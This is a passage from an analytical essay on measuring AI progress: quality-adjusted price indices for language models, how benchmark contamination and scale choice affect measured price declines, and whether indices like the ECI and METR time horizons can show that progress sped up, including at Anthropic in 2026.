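Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six flagged anchors. The ranking of the 496 models covered by both versions hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but prices fell much more slowly:

| Treatment of error | Annual log decline, all ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
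|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The drop under plausible values could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. The other two drops are much larger and clearly differ from zero.

In the earlier example, suppose a different set of tests gives models A, B, C and D capabilities of 1, 5, 2 and 6, instead of 1, 3, 2 and 4. Prices are the same, the order from weakest to strongest is still A, C, B, D, and average capability still rises by one point between January and July. But model B is now four points above model A instead of two, so β is ln(4)/4, or about 0.35, and the measured fall in price is 29% instead of 50%.

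In Zhu's data too, the change came from β. With the estimates treated as exact, removing the six anchors cut the median β from 1.00 to 0.48, while the gain in average capability changed little, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. Checking a capability scale against other rankings would not reveal such a problem. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a version that gave half the price decline would have passed that check just as easily.

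The lower rates aren't necessarily correct. Only four anchors remained after the exclusion, and Zhu's primary check had flagged three of them: OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML and METR's time horizons. The fourth, a set of hard mathematics problems, was too old for that check. Therefore, neither version of the scale is known to be free of contamination.

### The cheapest model above a fixed score

Other researchers use a fixed score on one benchmark instead of a capability scale. They find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date and fit a trend to the logarithms of those prices. The trend measures what a buyer with a fixed requirement could save by always switching to the cheapest suitable model.

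In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, using prices per token and leaving out reasoning models. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, fell by a factor of 40 per year.

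The fastest trends cover very short periods. Judging by the fitted prices in Epoch AI's data, the figure of 900 comes from GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That trend rests on four models released within seven months, during which the price fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Converting a seven-month fall to an annual rate makes the number much larger. The slowest trend, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the programming test HumanEval, covers 18 months. When Cottier and colleagues dropped all data from before 2024, the median rate rose from 50 to 200 times a year.

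*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance falls much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain from better methods of about three times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that it depends strongly on the chosen score.

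*The Price of Progress* also found that the price of running frontier models was rising by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always used the best model would therefore pay more, though it could cut its bill sharply by accepting last year's performance.

Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) puts the fall in AI prices at 13 times a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It measures the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token, so it can include reasoning models, which may use many more tokens per answer. In one example from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6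 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The 75% is adjusted for guessing, and Tom's Hardware gives the raw score as 81.25%.

How fast prices fall also depends on how long ago a model first reached the chosen score. The cost of a newly reached score falls by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later it falls by a factor of only 4.7 a year. A researcher who followed only old scores would therefore find a much slower decline. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This may explain some of the highest rates in the earlier Epoch AI study, which measured prices from the moment a model set a new record.

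These studies depend on a score meaning the same thing over time, though not on the distances between models. If a small, cheap model reaches 75% partly because it has memorised questions, the measured price falls too fast. GPQA Diamond, which all three studies use, is one of the six anchors that Zhu flagged. Two models with the same score on it may also differ greatly in writing, programming or reliability, which a fixed threshold on one test doesn't capture.

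A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Such subsidies would make a price index a misleading measure of technical progress, though it would still accurately measure what buyers pay.

### The OECD index and a comparison

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes an AI price index that adjusts for quality. The index draws on *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that prices fell by about 80% in roughly two years. Zhu gives the period as March 2023 to January 2025 and notes that the figure covers models for other media, such as images, as well as text. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports a similar fall, of nearly 80%, for text models alone between January 2024 and April 2026.

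The OECD measures the quality of text models with a weighted average of results from MMLU, GPQA, the LiveBench test suite and a ranking based on human preferences. This average therefore has the usual problems of a fixed basket, including the saturation of MMLU.

The OECD also adjusts the price for the hidden reasoning tokens that some providers charge for. According to OECD's *AIKoD data*, the formula is

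price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient.

With an input price of $1 and an output price of $4, a model that doesn't reason has a coefficient of 1 and a price of $1.75. A coefficient of 4 would raise the price to $4.75.

Converted to a common unit, the estimates are:

| Source | Held constant | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model index | the model itself | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.07 |
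| Zhu, hedonic index | estimated capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across methods and anchors) |
| André and colleagues | average benchmark quality | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 2.4 |
| OECD, text models | average benchmark quality | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | about 2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | a benchmark score | to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | a benchmark score, per question | since 2023 | 13 |
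| Epoch AI (Cottier and colleagues) | a benchmark score, per token | late 2021–early 2025 | 9 to 900 |

The hedonic and OECD indices show fairly similar price falls, but the fixed-score studies show much faster ones. One reason is that a hedonic index counts every model on sale, including expensive ones that few careful buyers would choose, while a fixed-score study follows only the cheapest model that reaches the score.

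That can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels on the capability scale. It fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year at the lower level and 2.3 at the higher one, both far below 13. Differences in the period, the chosen levels and the unit of output probably account for much of the remaining gap.

### Tokens, tasks and usage

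Most of these figures are prices per token, but users want completed tasks. If the price of a token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens on a task, the task costs 50% more. The OECD warns that this could happen with agents, which use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

Zhu tried to measure the price per task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The hedonic index changed by 0.31, 0.79 or −0.48 a year, depending on the window, and every interval included zero, so the result was inconclusive. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, so the index couldn't reflect changes in a model's token use.

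These results don't contradict Emberson and Roodman's finding of a 13-fold annual fall in the cost per question. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest at their level in that study. The cost per benchmark question also covers less than the cost per finished piece of work, which may include failed attempts and a person's time to check the result.

Zhu's indices also give every listing similar weight, however many people use it. For 56 models, Zhu had 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The hedonic index for these models fell by 1.94 a year unweighted and by 3.07 a year when weighted by tokens used. The weighted index may have fallen faster because customers favoured models that offered good value.

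Even the unweighted decline of 1.94 was nearly four times the 0.51 that Zhu found for the whole market, although the two estimates also differ in period and regression. The choice of models in the basket may therefore matter more than their weights.

### What could a statistical agency adopt?

Statistical agencies need price indices to separate growth in spending from growth in what people get for it. If spending on AI services doubles in a year, the matched-model decline of 0.07 implies that real output grows by a factor of 2.1. Zhu's main hedonic estimate implies a factor of 3.3, and the lowest and highest estimates in the anchor table imply factors of 2.8 and 4.9.

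Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that no official price index captures the decline in AI prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses the matched-model method for software in the consumer price index, with no hedonic adjustment.

A matched-model index is the safest choice for an official series because it requires no judgement about capability. Agencies should warn users that it probably understates the fall in prices. The hedonic index fell faster than the matched-model index in all six of Zhu's combinations of method and anchors, although the difference was not statistically significant in the three without the flagged anchors.

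An agency could publish a hedonic index next to it as an experimental series. Zhu recommends reporting the range across different treatments of error and testing the distances on the capability scale as well as the ranking. Using a single hedonic figure as the official measure of inflation would be risky, because a reasonable change of anchors can cut the measured decline by more than half. Refitting the capability scale can also change past values, which agencies generally can't revise in a consumer price index.

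Fixed-score studies are useful for tracking the cost of particular abilities, but they don't cover the whole market, so they can't replace a general price index.

Better data would improve all of these measures. Zhu's prices are list prices, and large customers often negotiate undisclosed discounts. An agency with the power to survey companies could collect data on the prices they pay and how much they spend on each model. It could also run the same tasks every month and record how many tokens each model uses. Researchers may be unable to reconstruct those counts later, because developers withdraw old models.

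## Can an index show that progress is speeding up?

Progress is speeding up if this year's improvement is larger than last year's. A model that beats last year's model shows only that AI has improved. Comparing the two improvements requires a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful, and a stable ranking doesn't guarantee one, as Zhu's price data showed.

### Three kinds of scale

The claim that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale, which gives an order, like the finishing places in a race. The claim that progress sped up requires an interval scale, on which equal differences also mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 20° to 30° is half as much warming as going from 100° to 120°, and converting to Fahrenheit doesn't change that. The claim that a model is "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Twenty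 seconds is twice as long as ten, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C because 0°C isn't a true zero.

Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30. Two simple conversions change the apparent pace:

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Gains | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, *x* | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10, then 10 | steady |
| 2^(*x*/10) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2, then 4 | speeds up |
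| ln *x* | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 0.69, then 0.41 | slows down |

The ranking is the same in every row, so it can't show which row is right.

The two best-known measures of AI progress differ in just this way. When the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, about 5 points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had fitted the relationship for models that appear in both datasets:

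time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58),

where *C* is capability on their original scale. Converted to index points, that is a doubling for every 4.5 points. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A model that gains 10 points a year would therefore see its horizon roughly quadruple each year, for example from 20 minutes to 80 and then to 320. On the ECI its progress is a straight line, and in minutes it is an explosion.

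### The case against any y-axis

The August 2026 online essay that supplied the earlier maths test example argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. A test score measures a tendency to answer certain questions correctly, and that tendency is related to the ability people care about. Both links can be loose if the scores are only used for ranking, but they have to be almost exact if the scores are used to measure the sizes of gaps. Someone who gets 6 questions out of 10 right is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but few people would say they are 50% better.

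The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, though according to the essay, the exact choice of curve probably matters little for the broad picture. The essay's larger concern is that people write new benchmarks in response to the models they have. Around 2024, they published many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The fitted slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The index may have tilted towards the new models' strengths, which would exaggerate their lead over older models.

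METR's task suite may have a similar flaw. It combines a set of very short tasks with a set of much longer ones, and the share of tasks that frontier models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where they finish the short set. If the same gain in capability raises scores more on the longer tasks, the share would rise faster from that point even if progress were steady. The ECI and the time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, but if so, they share a distortion and don't confirm each other.

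According to the essay, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady progress, because the time people need may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the times tables may take many times as long over a sum as an adult, without the adult being that many times better at maths. This explanation is more plausible than hours being a direct measure of capability. If they were, the 426-minute gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

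According to the essay, it is better to ask narrower questions, such as how many cyberattacks use AI, and economic figures are the least bad summary of AI's overall progress. The essay is right that benchmark scores can't prove that each point on a scale represents the same amount of progress, but a change in slope can be informative even on an imperfect scale.

### When a bend is still informative

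Rescaling an index can remove a bend in its trend only by stretching or squeezing the scale at a particular level. The frontier score on the ECI was about 127 when its faster trend began in April 2024. If the scale's spacing caused the bend, any group of models should seem to speed up as it passes 127, whenever that happens. If progress itself sped up, groups at different levels should speed up at around the same date. Open models are a poor test because they were too close behind the frontier, with Llama 3.1 405B passing 127 in July 2024. Small models that reached 127 later would be a better test.

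A bend also deserves more weight if it appears on measures with little content in common, or if it helps predict results that nobody used to fit the line. Either kind of evidence makes the bend less likely to be an accident of one basket, though it doesn't make the points equal.

### The speed-up of 2024

The best score on the ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. In the best fit, the break fell on 8 April 2024, and the score rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the middle 90% of the ratios of the later slope to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines generally fitted better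 than one, but Epoch AI didn't compare them with a smooth exponential curve.

The earlier slope rests on little evidence, because only six of the 17 records came before the break and the first four of those fell within 14 weeks. From Gopher, a DeepMind research model of December 2021, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the frontier rose by an average of 9.9 points a year. If we start instead from GPT-3.5, three months after Gopher, the average is 4.2 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the frontier rose by 16.6 points a year. Both comparisons show a speed-up, 1.7-fold starting from Gopher and fourfold starting from GPT-3.5, but missing older results could easily change its size.

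Developers never released three of the first four record-holders, but that matters less here because InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered to customers in January 2022, scored about the same as Gopher.

The date of the break is less certain. Epoch AI's original table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, four points above GPT-4o, which came out 11 days earlier. Its newer table dates the version that set a record at about that level to September 2024. Correcting the date would probably move the break later, closer to the September release of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

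METR's data also show a speed-up, which Epoch AI puts at 40% from October 2024. Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests a way to check whether the spacing of the time scale caused it. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so horizons should grow unusually fast while models cross that range. But between March 2023 and April 2024, when the frontier was inside it, the best horizon in Epoch AI's table rose only from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes. From December 2024 to November 2025, above that range, it rose from 39 to 289 minutes and doubled about every four months. That distortion should have hidden some of the speed-up, so it can't explain it. (The horizons of individual models are very uncertain, and there are few of them.)

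Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the 2024 speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. They also tried several ways of selecting and spacing the AI models, so that a busy release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

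Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the shape of the trend remains uncertain. WeirdML showed no speed-up.

Epoch AI attributes WeirdML's result to its limit of five attempts and its ban on outside tools, conditions that developers haven't recently trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The essay argues instead that the distortion didn't affect WeirdML because it is a single test with a gentle slope. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't show which is correct.

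The other three measures aren't fully independent either, because they all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The successful predictions are good evidence that scores on such tasks began rising faster in 2024, but much weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

### How soon could an index detect a speed-up?

Ho and colleagues used a simulation to test whether an index can show that progress is speeding up. They created a series of imaginary AI models whose capabilities suddenly started improving twice as fast, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They then generated scores, fitted their usual statistical model and looked for a break in the frontier's trend.

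With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered more than the size of the speed-up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the simulated pace never changed, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the conditions.

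A 38% false-alarm rate is a serious weakness for an early warning. If a real doubling has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and the method always detects one, it would raise a correct alarm 10% of the time and a false one 34% of the time (0.9 × 38%), so only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

In real data, the same method found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just under the twofold threshold they had set. Their slopes before and after the break convert to 8.4 and 16.4 index points a year, close to Epoch AI's figures. The two analyses use much of the same data, so this agreement is more a check on the calculation than independent evidence. The simulation also doesn't address the essay's main concern, because the simulated benchmarks get harder on a fixed schedule, regardless of what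 the models can do.

### Anthropic's faster pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the most dramatic recent estimate. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from mid-August to late October and let them interview about 15 employees. According to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. That range is a judgement, while the statistical estimate, based on Anthropic's AECI, is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

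The comparison period begins in March 2024, so it includes almost all of the earlier speed-up. If both estimates are right and the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's pace in 2026 was about 3.5 times the frontier's pace before April 2024.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's analysis included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which made that argument much harder to defend.

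Mixing released and unreleased models can make progress appear to speed up even if it hasn't, because a company finishes training a model some time before releasing it. In the AECI scores that Kaplan published in December, the gain from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, both public, was about 23 points a year. The gain from Fable 5 to Anthropic's unreleased November model was about 39 points a year. The second figure is too high because it dates one model from its release and the other from before its release. But the unreleased models alone gained 10.5 points between August and November, or about 42 a year, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though three months is a short time from which to estimate a yearly rate.

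The estimate also depends on where the faster period begins. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the change in pace for several starting points. Starting at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, or 1.9-fold. Starting at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend, and suspected that Mythos was ahead because of a one-time increase in size. The later internal models make a purely one-time gain less likely.

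Private benchmarks are harder to rule out as a cause. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the public ECI's existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed a jump. That would suggest Anthropic's choice of tests produced the jump. But a reader replied that the outside estimates came from Anthropic's own data, in which case they aren't an independent check.

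Readers can't settle these questions from METR's public report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that publishing it would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also gives reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up, including the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that other reasonable methods give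 a wider range than 1.5 to 2.8.

METR had some evidence from outside the index. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the increase in pace, and it found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But the surveys are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the twofold increase in pace.

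Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. Progress at Google DeepMind and Anthropic may really have differed, but the reports could also differ because the companies used different scales. As the series 10, 20, 30 shows, a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. Scoring both companies' models on the same public index would be a fairer comparison, but it would leave out the unreleased models that much of Anthropic's case depends on.

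### Extending the line

Ho and colleagues tested how well their scale would have predicted later progress. They extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. This is a fairly good result for a straight line, because they had deliberately picked the worst moment for a forecast, just before a new method arrived. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Extending Epoch AI's slower slope from April 2024 would have given a worse forecast, about 141 for November 2025, when the actual figure was 154.

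Converting such a forecast to hours magnifies the error. If the time horizon doubles every 5 points, a forecast that misses by 13 points puts the horizon off by a factor of six. Ho and colleagues also extended their trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval assumes that the trend continues and that the link between capability and hours holds far beyond the data.

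The choice of tasks can matter as much as the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks are around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, up from the author's earlier expectation of about four times. If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress, so two forecasters who agree on the pace of AI could give dates that far apart for "month-long tasks" because they have different tasks in mind. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecasts a one-month horizon on software work by the end of 2027 if horizons keep doubling every four months, and specifies work that requires little background knowledge.

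### Settling a forecast after the test has changed

In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* gave three possible paths for METR's measure. In the first, it doubled every seven months, the original rate. In the second, it kept doubling every 3.5 months, the recent rate. In the third, the doubling time lengthened from 3.5 months back to seven by the end of 2026. The post acknowledged that the recent speed-up could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks.

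The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, seems to support the second path. But METR changed its test suite again in November, and the January revision alone had shortened the measured doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth. The January suite is now too easy to settle the question, and the November suite differs from the test the post described.

Even a forecast about a single model can depend on the version of the task suite. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes on METR's original suite and 214 minutes on the January one, so a forecast that it would reach three hours would have been correct only on the January suite.

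Scher forecast that a model trained with relatively little compute would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by September 2026, but the forecast can no longer be tested on the original version of the index. Comparing the leading models' scores under successive versions gives an equivalent target for version 4.3, but the result depends on the method. Scaling by the ratios between those scores turns 65 into about 33, while subtracting the differences in points turns it into about 25. A small model that scored 30 would fulfil the forecast only under the second method.

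Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by naming the version of the test in advance, along with a rule for linking it to any replacement. Keeping the old tests and the software needed to run them also helps, but none of these steps lets a test measure further progress once future models saturate it.

Another option is to use a past period of progress as the unit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a more than threefold speed-up, defined as each year bringing as much progress as the previous three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The question can remain usable after any particular benchmark becomes outdated, but someone still has to judge whether a year's progress matches that of those three years.

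The multiple also depends heavily on the comparison period. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150, a gain of about 31 points in three years, or roughly 10 a year. Anthropic put its earlier pace at about 15.5 AECI points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 29. If points on the two indices are comparable, 29 points a year is nearly three times the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The pace that METR described as a doubling in 2026 would then be close to the threefold speed-up in its own survey.
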